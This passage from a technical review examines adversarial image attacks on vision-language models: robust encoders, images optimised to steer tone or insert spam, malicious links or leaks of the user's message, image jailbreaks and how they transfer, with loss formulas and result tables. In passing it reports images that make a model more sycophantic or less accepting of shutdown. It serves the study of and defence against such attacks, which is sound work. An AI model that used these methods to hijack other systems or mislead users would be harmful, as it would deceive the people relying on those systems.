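Hossain and Imteaj also found that robust encoders reduced harmful output. Under the ImgJP attack, Sim-CLIP+, their version of Sim-CLIP, reduced harmful answers from 34% to 19.3% with Vicuna and from 28% to 15% with Llama 2. FARE⁴ reduced them to 24% and 18.3%, respectively. But the robust encoders probably had an easier test than in the experiments by Malik and colleagues. The ImgJP image came from MiniGPT-4, and the researchers made only two VisualAdv images, one per budget, apparently using LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. An attacker who knew the encoder had been replaced would compute a new image on the robust one.

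This may explain why the two studies disagree about FARE⁴ at 128/255. Hossain and Imteaj found that it reduced toxic outputs from 62% to 36% with Llama 2, while Malik and colleagues, who attacked the FARE⁴ model directly, counted more toxic outputs with it than with CLIP. The studies also used different language models and toxicity classifiers.

Cleaning the image worked about as well as replacing the encoder in Hossain and Imteaj's tests. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model, reduced the 62% to between 33% and 35% with ordinary CLIP. As with random noise alone, success against a fixed image doesn't show that the defence would withstand an attacker who plans for it. Hossain and Imteaj also describe Sim-CLIP+ as "obfuscating gradients", which would be concerning if they mean gradient masking.

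Robust encoders also reduced harmful answers under HADES. This attack combines perturbations with harmful pictures and readable text, so its success rates aren't comparable with those above. When Sim-CLIP+ replaced CLIP, the success rate for requests about violence, as judged by the model Beaver-7B, fell from 84% to 64.1% with Llama 2 and from 96% to 72.3% with Vicuna. FARE⁴ reduced the rates less, to 74.5% and 77%. Part of the improvement may be because FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ both make LLaVA much worse at reading text, and a model that can't read a harmful instruction in a picture is less likely to follow it.

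## Attacks that steer answers, and the explicit-instruction baseline

A steering attack perturbs an image so that the model still describes the picture but changes the tone, language or content of its answers. Shown the sheep photograph, a steered model might write "Two neglected sheep stand in a bleak field". The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in an attack on refusals the user is usually the attacker. The victim found the picture on a website, and the attacker doesn't know what the victim will ask about it. The answer has to make sense, or the victim will notice something wrong.

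VQA accuracy can't measure steering, because a steered answer may be correct. Researchers instead measure the share of answers that have the property the attacker wants. Some answers have that property without an attack. For example, "There are two sheep in the field" is already neutral, formal and in English. Comparing with answers to the clean image reveals such cases, but it doesn't show how far the model could have been steered. If a perturbed image makes 20% of the answers Spanish, the attack may be weak, or the model may hardly be able to describe pictures in Spanish. Asking for Spanish in the text prompt helps distinguish between these explanations.

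### Three conditions and twelve goals

In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested each question under three conditions: a clean image alone, a clean image with an explicit instruction, and a perturbed image with no instruction. The instruction was part of the user's prompt. To get a positive tone, for example, the prompt included an instruction to answer "with a positive spin".

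They attacked MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, both with Vicuna-13B, and a LLaVA with Llama 2 13B. They used ten images from COCO and five from ImageNet. For each image, ChatGPT wrote 100 questions and answered them in the style the attacker wanted. PGD then looked for one perturbation that made all the training answers more likely:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\left(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, p_i,\, y_i^{z}\right),$$

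where $y_i^{z}$ is ChatGPT's answer to question $p_i$ in style $z$. The budget was 32/255, four times the usual 8/255, and the attack ran for 2,000 steps. It used 40 of the questions for each image and kept the other 60 for testing, which makes 900 test answers per goal.

The researchers used separate classifiers to label the tone, formality and language of each answer. They used ChatGPT to judge its political slant and whether it promoted an investment scheme called Bitconnect (the "spam" goal). The last goal was a link to a malicious site, which they checked by searching for the link's exact text. The table gives their results for LLaVA, with a ratio calculated from them.

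| Goal | Clean image | Explicit instruction | Perturbed image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 13% | 68% | 41% | 0.51 |
| Negative | 3% | 25% | 5% | 0.09 |
| Neutral | 84% | 82% | 85% | −0.5 |
| English | 100% | 100% | 100% | undefined |
| Spanish | 0% | 1% | 21% | 21 |
| French | 0% | 8% | 31% | 3.9 |
| Formal | 98% | 98% | 99% | undefined |
| Informal | 2% | 2% | 36% | undefined |
| Republican slant | 0% | 27% | 18% | 0.67 |
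| Democratic slant | 0% | 37% | 15% | 0.41 |
| Spam | 0% | 9% | 33% | 3.7 |
| Malicious link | 0% | 9% | 25% | 2.8 |

The attack's three highest success rates are for English, formal and neutral answers, but it barely raises these rates above those for clean images. Averaged over the twelve goals, the success rate is 42% with the attack and 25% with clean images.

Zhang and colleagues describe their images as comparable to explicit instructions. On average they are, since the instructions score 39%, but the two differ widely on particular kinds of answer. The instruction produced negative answers five times as often as the image did, while the image produced Spanish far more often.

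### The ratio of the image's effect to the instruction's

With $s$ for the share of answers that have the wanted property, the ratio in the table is

$$\frac{s_{\text{attacked}} - s_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{instructed}} - s_{\text{clean}}}.$$

This ratio is 0 if the image has no effect and 1 if the image works as well as the explicit instruction. For a positive tone, it is (41 − 13)/(68 − 13) ≈ 0.51, so the image had about half the effect of the instruction.

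The ratio is useful only when the instruction clearly works. For informal answers, the instruction had no effect, so the ratio is undefined even though the image raised the share by 34 points. For Spanish, the image raised the share by 21 points and the instruction by only one. The published 1% is rounded from a value between 0.5% and 1.5%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 14 to 42. The image had a real effect, but saying it was 21 times as effective as the instruction would mean little.

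A ratio can also look sensible when both methods have failed. InstructBLIP gave negative answers to 26% of questions with clean images, 2% when told to be negative and 18% with the perturbed image. Both methods lowered the share they were meant to raise, yet the ratio is 0.33. It's safer to report all three shares and calculate the ratio only where the instruction raised the share by much more than the sampling error. That error is larger here than it would be for 900 independent answers, because the answers come from only 15 images.

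### Why an image might do more than an instruction

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that LLaVA's training on image descriptions suppressed some of Llama 2's ability to follow instructions, and that the perturbed images restore it. Because LLaVA's image vectors go into the prompt, a perturbed image can work like a soft prompt, which is a set of vectors that are tuned to steer a language model but don't correspond to any words. MiniGPT-4 answered in Spanish 79% of the time when asked and 80% with the perturbed image, which fits the conjecture because the model had no suppressed ability to restore.

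This explanation fits InstructBLIP less well. The model answered in Spanish 1% of the time when asked to and 37% of the time when given the perturbed image. But its developers kept its language model, Vicuna, frozen during instruction training, so that training can't have removed anything from Vicuna. The restriction on its answers may instead come from the Q-Former, which learned to produce vectors that draw certain kinds of answers from Vicuna. A perturbed image changes those vectors and could lift the restriction.

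A simpler possible explanation is that the image was optimised for 2,000 steps on Spanish answers, while the instruction was a single untuned English sentence. A reworded instruction, or one in Spanish, might have done much better. Giving the same instructions to Llama 2 without the vision parts would help to test the conjecture, which holds only if Llama 2 follows instructions that LLaVA ignores.

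What the image learns to imitate also matters, as earlier work on the same kind of LLaVA suggests. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, which they first released in 2023, developed a method called Prompt Matching. It looks for an image $\hat{x}$ that makes the model respond as if an ordinary image $I$ had come with a text instruction $p$ before the question $q$:

$$M(\hat{x},\, q) \approx M(I,\, p + q).$$

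Here $M$ stands for the probabilities the model gives to each next token. Matching these probabilities is more informative than matching finished answers, because an instruction about the Eiffel Tower shifts them slightly even when it doesn't change the answer.

LLaVA was told in an instruction that the Eiffel Tower is now in Rome, then asked 20 questions whose answers depend on the tower's location, such as which river runs beside it.

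| Condition | Answers consistent with Rome |
|---|---|
| Clean image | 0% |
| Perturbed image, 8/255 | 5% |
| Perturbed image, 16/255 | 10% |
| Perturbed image, 32/255 | 40% |
| Perturbed image, 64/255 | 70% |
| Image without a budget | 85% |
| Explicit instruction | 100% |

Here the instruction always works, so the ratio equals the image's success rate. Bailey and colleagues treat the instruction as an upper bound on how well the image can work, which makes sense because they train the image to copy the instruction's effect. Zhang and colleagues trained their images on ChatGPT's answers instead, so LLaVA's poor response to the Spanish instruction did not limit how well their images could work.

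### Optimised text as a baseline

An attacker with the model's weights can search for text that works better than an explicit instruction a person might write. Bailey and colleagues did this with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to choose replacement tokens in a short, usually meaningless string. They compared the resulting text with images that force LLaVA to produce a fixed sentence containing a malicious link, or to copy the user's message into an email command that would send it to the attacker.

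| Goal | Image, 2/255 | Image, 4/255 | Image, 32/255 | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0% | 94% | 100% | 13.5% |
| Leaking the user's message | 0% | 80% | 96% | 0% |

The image attacks do far better, but the comparison favours them in two ways. The string had 32 tokens, which Bailey and colleagues describe as the number LLaVA uses for an image, but that is BLIP-2's number. LLaVA uses at least 256, so the image had at least eight times as many positions. Scoring for the fixed sentence also required an exact match, and most of the text attack's failures contained the whole sentence followed by a few stray tokens. On harmful requests, where the scoring was looser, optimised text reached 82%, more than the image at 4/255.

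These two goals aren't steering, because the output is unrelated to the picture or the question. The results suggest that steering is harder. Producing a fixed sentence took a budget of only 4/255, while at 16/255 the false belief about the Eiffel Tower appeared in just 10% of answers.

### Whether the answers still describe the picture

Zhang and colleagues checked this by asking each model whether the original label described the perturbed image. LLaVA said yes for 96% of perturbed images and 100% of clean ones. They also had ChatGPT judge whether each answer was relevant to the clean image and the question, and 96% of LLaVA's answers were. An image optimised with the same budget to produce harmful text scored 30% on the label question and 0% on relevance. Answers therefore stay relevant to the image because ChatGPT wrote the training answers about that particular image, not because the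 budget is small.

LLaVA's steering images changed the encoder's features more than harmless edits such as flips and JPEG compression did. Cosine similarity to the clean image's features was 0.34 for the steering images, 0.41 for the harmless edits, 0.31 for the harmful-text image and 0.23 for unrelated images. Zhang and colleagues accept that the perturbed images lose some of the original content.

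Relevance is also a lenient test, because "Three charming sheep enjoy the sunshine" is relevant to a photograph of two sheep under a grey sky. Testing the steered models on VQAv2 questions would show whether they still get details such as numbers and colours right.

### What automatic scoring can miss

The sentiment classifier was trained on tweets, where a gloomy word usually reflects the writer's mood, but in an image description it may reflect the subject. Even without an attack, the classifier could label an accurate description of a ruined barn as negative and a cheerful description of a birthday party as positive. Comparing with the clean-image condition removes part of this error, but only if the perturbation doesn't change which objects the model mentions.

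The attack may also have tuned the images to the classifiers used to evaluate them. The researchers used those classifiers to check the training answers ChatGPT wrote, and generated a new set if fewer than 80% passed. The perturbed images were therefore trained on text that mostly satisfied the classifiers, an advantage the explicit instruction didn't have.

InstructBLIP's formality scores look like a classifier problem too. The classifier counted 94% of its answers as formal with clean images, but only 13% when the model was told to be formal. The instruction may have led it to write fragments that the classifier doesn't recognise as formal. Reading a few dozen answers would settle this.

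*VisInject* (2026) uses a language model as judge, but gives it the clean and attacked answers side by side. The judge rates how far the attacked answer departs from the clean one and whether it contains the attacker's idea where the clean answer doesn't. An attack that turns the description into nonsense gets a high rating for disruption and none for injection. An attack gets no credit for a neutral answer if the clean answer was already neutral. Every judgement therefore takes the clean-image baseline into account, although the judge can still make mistakes.

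### Budgets, simple defences and other target models

Steering a model's answers seems to require larger perturbations than making them wrong. On MiniGPT-4, positive answers rose from 18% to 44% when each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, but only to 26% at 16/255. Limiting the Euclidean size of the whole change worked better. At a limit of 24, 83% of answers were positive, compared with 61% from the explicit instruction. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 image by 16/255 also gives a Euclidean size of about 24, so the two limits allow roughly the same total change. The Euclidean limit, however, lets the attack concentrate that change where it has the most effect.

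JPEG compression reduced positive answers to 23%, close to the clean rate. Zhang and colleagues write that Gaussian noise gave similar protection, but in their own results positive answers rose to 66% with noise. An attack that placed a visible patch at varying positions still reached 52% after JPEG compression.

They also tested other models using the images computed on MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-13B. Each cell gives the share of answers with the intended tone, first for clean images and then for the transferred ones.

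| Target model | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, Vicuna 7B | 15% → 32% | 12% → 43% | 73% → 86% |
| MiniGPT-4, Llama 2 7B | 26% → 44% | 5% → 35% | 69% → 86% |
| LLaVA, Llama 2 13B | 13% → 47% | 3% → 12% | 84% → 59% |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna 13B | 11% → 31% | 26% → 42% | 63% → 88% |
| GPT-4o | 28% → 23% | 5% → 6% | 67% → 83% |

Zhang and colleagues call the transfer robust for the open models. One reason for caution is that they tried ten versions of each image and reported the most successful, which raises the figures even if the versions differ only by chance. They did not do this for the clean images.

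Oddly, the transferred images made 47% of LLaVA's answers positive and 12% negative, while images computed directly on LLaVA made only 41% positive and 5% negative. This suggests that the direct attack was weak and, if so, that the low ratios in the LLaVA table understate how far an image can steer the model. The image meant to keep LLaVA neutral made it less neutral, perhaps because perturbations of this size shift the tone whatever tone they were optimized for. Random noise at 32/255 would be a useful control to test this.

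Bailey and colleagues found that images optimized to make a model output a fixed sentence had a 0% success rate when transferred from LLaVA to BLIP-2 or from BLIP-2 to LLaVA. An image optimized on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together succeeded on them 99.8% and 80.6% of the time, but never on BLIP-2. Producing an exact sentence is a much stricter test than changing the tone, since some answers have the target tone even when the image is unmodified.

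### Instructions in the system prompt

All the explicit instructions so far were in the user's prompt. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to set the model's general behaviour. Many newer models learn to give it priority, so an instruction placed there can be a stronger baseline. The attacker controls only the image and can't change the system prompt.

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Phi*, used a system prompt as a baseline for both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2 Vision (11B). Their attack works with pairs of answers to the same question, one that fits the attacker's aim ($r_t$) and one that opposes it ($r_o$). It makes the former more likely and the latter less likely, relative to the clean image:

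$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P(r_t \mid x+\delta, p)}{P(r_t \mid x, p)} - \beta \log \frac{P(r_o \mid x+\delta, p)}{P(r_o \mid x, p)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to these changes. The budget was 16/255.

In three tasks, the attacker wants the model to criticize a city, a pizza or a person. In the other three, the image joins two opposite scenes, and the attacker wants the model to prefer one of them. The table shows how often each model picked the attacker's answer from two options.

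| Task | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, system prompt | LLaVA, perturbed | Llama, clean | Llama, system prompt | Llama, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 18.5% | 31.5% | 74.1% | 1.9% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| Pizza | 11.8% | 41.5% | 50.0% | 5.9% | 82.4% | 88.2% |
| Person | 0.0% | 33.3% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Technology over nature | 38.6% | 59.1% | 77.3% | 27.3% | 63.6% | 90.9% |
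| War over peace | 27.3% | 38.2% | 67.3% | 14.6% | 72.7% | 78.2% |
| Power over humility | 42.2% | 57.8% | 64.4% | 37.8% | 64.4% | 75.6% |
| Average | 23.1% | 43.6% | 65.5% | 16.3% | 69.4% | 80.5% |

Llama's cross-attention layers don't prevent steering. The image moved Llama by 64 points on average and LLaVA by 42. Yet the ratio of the image's effect to the system prompt's is lower for Llama (1.2) than for LLaVA (2.1), because Llama follows system prompts much better. The ratio is therefore a poor way to rank models by robustness, since a weak response to the system prompt raises it even when the attack is no stronger.

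Each task used a single image and a few dozen test questions, so the comparison between the two models is rough. A model choosing at random would pick the attacker's option half the time, so LLaVA's rise from 11.8% to 50.0% on the pizza task could mean either that the image steered its answers or that it impaired LLaVA's ability to choose between the options.

GPT-4o scored the written answers from 1 to 5 for how well they served the attacker's aim. On the pizza, LLaVA's score rose from 1.47 to 4.09, so its written answers had become critical too. On the city, it scored 1.06 with the clean image, 1.02 with the system prompt and 4.00 with the perturbed image. The system prompt had changed some of LLaVA's multiple-choice answers without making its descriptions any more critical. For Llama and the person, the system prompt was more effective than the perturbed image in multiple choice, but the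 perturbed image scored higher on written answers, at 3.13 compared with 1.86.

GPT-4o's scores have their own bias. Only detailed answers can get the top score, so a short criticism that follows the system prompt perfectly gets a 4. GPT-4o was also given an example of the answer the attacker wanted, in the same style as the answers used to train the attack.

Lan and colleagues varied the perturbation budget for LLaVA and the city. The score was 1.85 at 4/255, 2.22 at 8/255 and 4.00 at 16/255, which again suggests that steering needs a larger budget than the usual 8/255.

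System prompts can also fail to steer a model as intended. Phute and Balakrishnan (2025), in *VISOR*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. LLaVA scored 69.1 without steering. A system prompt meant to raise the score gave 67.9, and one meant to lower it gave 67.4. Steering images lowered it to 39.3 but raised it only to 69.8. On questions about accepting a shutdown, LLaVA scored 52.3 without steering. System prompts and images raised that score about equally, to 60.8 and 60.2, but images lowered it to 37.2, compared with 49.8 for system prompts.

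In their follow-up, *VISOR++*, Balakrishnan and Phute (2025) let each pixel take any value (a budget of 255/255), because the questions don't concern a picture and any image will do. They also computed an image on LLaVA and another open model, IDEFICS2, and tested it on Llama 3.2 Vision, with a random image as the control. It lowered the score for accepting a shutdown by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised sycophancy by 0.022 when it was meant to lower it.

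The system-prompt baseline is mostly missing for newer models. Lan and colleagues also attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, raising the rate at which it chose the attacker's answer from 3.7% to 66.7% on the city question and from 5.5% to 40.0% on the war-over-peace question. They report results only for clean and perturbed images on this model, so it's unclear whether a plain instruction in the system prompt would have had as large an effect.

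## Whether an attack on one architecture works on another

Transfer attacks matter most when the target is a closed model or a company's private version of an open one. Transfer tests also show how much an attack depends on one architecture, which varies with the attacker's goal. Images that make one model misdescribe a photograph often mislead other models too, even those with a different connector and language model. However, images that bypass one model's refusals have mostly failed on others.

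### Changing what a public encoder sees

To mislead an unknown model about a picture's content, an attacker can work with public encoders alone. Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, start with a photograph $x$ and a false caption $y^{\text{tgt}}$. They take $S$ public CLIP models, each with an image encoder $E_i$ and a text encoder $T_i$, and look for the perturbation that makes the photograph match the false caption best on average:

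$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \frac{1}{S} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \cos\left(E_i(x+\delta),\, T_i(y^{\text{tgt}})\right).$$

For the sheep photograph, the false caption might be "a man riding a moped". An untargeted version pushes the features away from the true caption instead. Neither version uses the target's connector or language model.

If the target model uses the same frozen encoder as the attacker, it computes exactly the features that the attacker computed. A different encoder computes different features, but encoders trained on similar captioned web images may respond to similar patterns and so make similar mistakes. Averaging over several encoders favours perturbations that exploit what those encoders have in common.

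Schlarmann and colleagues tested transfer between LLaVA-1.5-7B and OpenFlamingo-9B, which share CLIP ViT-L/14 but have different connectors and language models. They used their ensemble attack to perturb COCO photographs for one model at 4/255, then gave the perturbed photographs to the other. The table shows CIDEr scores with ordinary CLIP and with FARE⁴, their version of CLIP trained on attacked images.

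| Images | LLaVA, CLIP | OpenFlamingo, CLIP | LLaVA, FARE⁴ | OpenFlamingo, FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 115.5 | 79.7 | 102.4 | 74.1 |
| Computed on LLaVA with CLIP | 3.1 | 8.3 | 105.3 | 75.7 |
| Computed on OpenFlamingo with CLIP | 25.5 | 1.1 | 108.8 | 79.9 |

With ordinary CLIP, adversarial images computed on LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's caption score by 90%, and those computed on OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's by 78%. OpenFlamingo's cross-attention gave little protection against images made for LLaVA, a projection model. The attacks ran through the whole source model, so they could have relied on quirks of its language model. But most of the damage must have been in CLIP's features, because it carried over from LLaVA's language model, Vicuna, to OpenFlamingo's, MPT.

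The two directions may differ because the attack stops once the source model's caption scores low enough. OpenFlamingo writes weaker captions even before an attack, so images attacked using it may have reached that point with less damage to the features.

None of the transferred images measurably harmed a model with FARE⁴. Some attacked scores are higher than the clean ones because they come from a smaller sample. But Schlarmann and colleagues computed all the images with ordinary CLIP. FARE⁴ is public, and a direct attack through it cut LLaVA's score to 40.9, so an attacker who suspected that a model used it would have a better starting point than ordinary CLIP.

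### Refusals in more than 40 models

An image jailbreak is an image that gets a model to answer harmful requests. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested whether such images transfer among more than 40 open models, including 18 they trained and released. Most of the models came from Prismatic, a suite whose models differ in encoder, language model or training data. The encoders were CLIP, SigLIP, or SigLIP combined with DINOv2, and the language models included Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma.

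The researchers optimised each image to work with many requests, apparently without a perturbation budget. Claude 3 Opus scored the answers on whether they were both harmful and useful to the person asking. The researchers also compared each optimised image with its starting image, a baseline that many refusal studies lack.

The first experiment attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded against its target in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. None of the images worked on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model.

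Next, the researchers formed three groups of eight models and optimised one image for each group. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, including with requests not used to optimise it, but on no model outside the group. Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one.

Partial transfer appeared only between closely related models. Schaeffer and colleagues took four Prismatic models that started from the same CLIP encoder, the same Vicuna language model and the same random connector weights. The first was trained on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, and the others on the same data plus more. An attack image computed on the first model raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model.

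Attacks also transferred less well as a single model continued to train. An image computed on a model after one pass through its training data was tested on later versions of that model. After three passes, the score was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% the model reached without an attack. A company that fine-tunes an open model may therefore inherit some of its weaknesses to published images, but enough further training could remove most of them.

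When Schaeffer and colleagues attacked eight models at once, all closely related to the target, the attack worked on most targets nearly as well as a direct attack. It had no effect on the one exception, a model with the same parts but a different training schedule. Its developers had trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model, while the other models skipped the first stage.

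### Why captions transfer and refusals don't

A shared encoder seems to be why LLaVA and OpenFlamingo fail on the same images, but it can't fully explain whether an attack transfers. Many of the models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested also shared an encoder, and jailbreaks still didn't transfer between them.

Some attacks require a more specific output from the target model than others. An untargeted caption attack succeeds if the target gives any wrong description of the image. In *Break the Visual Perception*, the attack transferred even though the models gave unrelated wrong descriptions of the same perturbed image. A jailbreak succeeds only if the target gives a useful answer to a request it would normally refuse. The need for a specific output may also explain why images that forced LLaVA to produce a fixed sentence failed on BLIP-2.

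But an attack that aims for a specific result can still transfer. As the results on newer models show, Kwak and colleagues often got unknown models to describe a scene of their choosing. Transfer may depend on whether the encoder represents what the attacker wants. CLIP has features for a man on a moped, and developers train every vision-language model to describe such a scene when it receives those features. CLIP presumably has no feature that means "answer harmful requests", so the attacker has to find an unusual pattern that happens to have this effect on one language model through one connector.

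The failed transfer to the model with the different training schedule fits this account, since that model had an identical encoder and its language model started from the same weights. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way image features enter the language model plays a critical role in transfer. Two connectors trained on the same photographs learn to pass on roughly the same content for ordinary pictures, but nothing in training makes their outputs match for features that no photograph produces.

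Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom, so the attack can overfit to the models it was computed on. A 512 × 512 image with 256 possible values per channel has about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions. The text attacks that had transferred between language models came from only about $10^{100}$ possible strings. This would explain why attacking eight models at once was as easy as attacking one.

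The attacker's freedom to change pixels can't by itself explain the contrast with captions, though. At 4/255, each color channel of a pixel can take at most nine values, which still allows about $10^{143{,}000}$ versions of a 224 × 224 photograph, yet Schlarmann and colleagues' images transferred. Overfitting probably matters more when the attack's goal depends on one model's details. That would also explain why adding closely related models to the attacked group helped and adding unrelated ones didn't.

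The two studies differ in several ways besides the attacker's goal, including the budget and the models. A cleaner test would compute both kinds of attack on the same Prismatic models, from the same photographs and with the same budget, then have the other models caption the jailbreak images. If those models gave wrong captions but still refused harmful requests, the images would be disrupting them without achieving the attacker's goal.

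### Untargeted attacks on newer open models

The models in the 2024 transfer studies had old encoders, most of them frozen. *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested attacks built on CLIP ViT-L/14, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, against seven open models that use other encoders. The developers of several of these models trained the encoder further along with the language model.

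Their attack pushes the image's features away from its true caption and adds a term that weakens the differences between patches. In each of six middle layers of CLIP, it subtracts the average patch vector from every patch vector, leaving only how each patch differs from the average. It then finds the ten strongest patterns in these differences and shrinks them. In the sheep photograph, one of these patterns might separate the sheep from the grass.

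The finding that motivated this term is also evidence about why attacks transfer. Li and colleagues tested several existing attacks on CLIP, EVA-CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT. In all four encoders, the attacks weakened the ten strongest patterns relative to the next forty, and stronger attacks weakened them more. The same image apparently damages different encoders in similar ways.

GPT-4o scored each caption from 0 to 100 for how well its meaning matched the human captions. The table also gives VQAv2 accuracy in per cent.

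| Target model | Caption score, clean | Caption score, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, fine-tuned on COCO | 77.3 | 56.1 | 57.9 | 40.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 63.7 | 16.4 | 48.0 | 31.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 82.0 | 43.0 | 81.5 | 60.2 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 73.9 | 26.7 | 76.1 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.5 | 26.9 | 81.0 | 52.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 79.6 | 29.9 | 80.2 | 54.9 |
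| InternVL3-8B | 79.8 | 27.2 | 79.5 | 54.2 |

An attack can transfer between models that don't share an encoder. Four of the five newer models lost more than 60% of their caption score, and LLaVA-OneVision lost nearly half.

Li and colleagues report that the models were slightly more robust on questions than on captions, and most robust on yes/no questions. Under attack, the models' average accuracy on yes/no questions fell only from 82.7% to 68.7%. But the question-only model from *Making the V in VQA Matter* scored 67.0% on such questions without seeing the image. By that rough baseline, the models kept only 11% of the image's contribution to accuracy on yes/no questions, less than the 13% they kept for numbers and the 26% for all other answers.

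The attack had advantages that a real attacker might not have. It used the human captions of each test photograph, although an attacker could write a caption. One of its components learned from the COCO test set, the source of the 1,000 test photographs. The comparison with older attacks is even less fair, because those attacks aimed at a chosen caption and Li and colleagues scored them only on how far the answers moved from the true answer.

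Li and colleagues also compared different sizes within a model family. The language model's size made little difference, with the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL getting similar caption scores under attack. InternVL3 models with a 6-billion-parameter encoder did better than those with a 300-million-parameter one, and the paper concludes that larger encoders tend to be more robust. In a transfer attack, however, an encoder can also do better because it is less like the source encoder. The source here, CLIP ViT-L/14, is about the size of the smaller InternViT, so the larger one may have done better because it was more robust or because it was less similar. A white-box attack on both sizes could separate these explanations.

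Encoders trained on attacked images again stopped most of the transfer. On captions, a LLaVA with the encoder from *Robust CLIP* fell only from 68.5 to 62.6, and a model from *Robust-LLaVA* fell from 68.6 to 66.9. Both scored far lower on clean images than LLaVA-OneVision, which is also newer.

### Making newer models describe a chosen scene

Kwak and colleagues set a harder goal. They paired each of 1,000 photographs with the caption of an unrelated COCO image and tried to make ten unknown models, five of them open, describe the unrelated scene. The source encoders were three CLIP models, none of them the ViT-L/14 that LLaVA uses, and the perturbation budget was 16/255. The language model gpt-oss-20b scored how similar the target's caption was to the false one, and a score above 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success.

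Before the attack starts, Qwen3-VL-8B captions the photograph, and the researchers record which regions it attends to most. The attack then changes one region at a time, starting with those and moving outwards. The table compares it with FOA-Attack, which instead picks regions at random from the whole image.

| Target model | FOA-Attack | Stage-wise attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65% | 67% |
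| Qwen3-VL-235B | 62% | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% | 25% |

The new attack did better on every target, but much of its success didn't depend on attention. When it started from randomly chosen regions instead, its success rate on Qwen3-VL-235B fell only from 64.8% to 62.9%, and when it started from the least attended regions, the rate fell to 60.5%. Moving between regions mattered more. When the attack stayed on a single region, its success rate on Llama 4 fell from 46% to 38%.

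Kwak and colleagues' main results don't include a rate for clean images, but an older attack in the same comparison gives a rough idea of it. X-Transfer produced the false caption in at most 1% of attempts on every target, even though it changed pixel values by about 52/255 on average, far over the budget. Captions evidently rarely match an unrelated scene by accident, so almost all of the 67% on LLaVA must come from the attack.

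It's harder to say which of these models is the most robust. The ranking is the same for both attacks, but both used the same three CLIP models, so the ranking could reflect how closely each target's encoder resembles CLIP. Gemma's rate might also be low because it described many attacked images wrongly, but not as the chosen scene. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the false captions, which may favour larger Qwen models that describe pictures in a similar style.

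The attack worked on Llama 4 despite the model's early fusion. In nearly half of the attempts, Llama 4 described the scene the attackers had chosen, although they had used only public CLIP models to compute the images.

### One perturbation for many images

Some newer models answer questions about several images at once. An attacker who posts pictures online might control only some of those images and can't know in what order the model will receive them. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) therefore used universal perturbations, fixed patterns that can be added to any image. It used two such patterns at 12/255, learned on 17,000 examples with the model Mantis-CLIP.

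Unlike the encoder attacks, LAMP targets the language model's attention. One part of its loss makes the tokens of clean images attend more to those of perturbed images, so that the attack's effect spreads to the clean images. Another part keeps the image tokens from attending to labels such as "image 2", so that the attack works wherever the perturbed images appear in the input. If LAMP transferred well, it would be evidence that attacks on a language model's internal computation can work across architectures.

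The reported error rates, averaged over five sets of multi-image questions, were 71.9% for Mantis-CLIP, 78.9% for LLaVA-1.6 and 79.9% for Qwen-VL-Chat. The researchers had not used LLaVA-1.6 or Qwen-VL-Chat to compute the patterns.

An attack normally works best on the model it was computed on. Ishmam and colleagues computed theirs on Mantis, but report higher success rates on other models. This suggests that the rates include many mistakes the models would have made without an attack. The study counts every wrong answer as a success, and its results don't include the error rate on clean images. Ishmam and colleagues chose Mantis because it is the best open model family for multi-image tasks, so the other models probably make more mistakes on clean images.

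Mistakes the models would make without an attack are unlikely to explain all the errors. *LAMP* (2026) lists rival attacks on the same models in its appendix, and the weakest of them gives a rough upper limit for the error rate on clean images. On NLVR2, a test of whether a sentence about two photographs is true, one rival attack left Mantis-CLIP wrong 19.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% under LAMP. The effect is large, although it only reduces the model to about the accuracy of random guessing.

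The comparison figures aren't reliable enough to settle the question. One of the competing attacks, adapted from Schaeffer and colleagues' attack, has the same rates on VILA-1.5 as on LLaVA-1.6, to two decimal places, on all five tests. On Mantis-CLIP, its five rates match those of a different attack. At least some of these numbers must be copying errors.

### Whether the newer results overturn the finding on refusals

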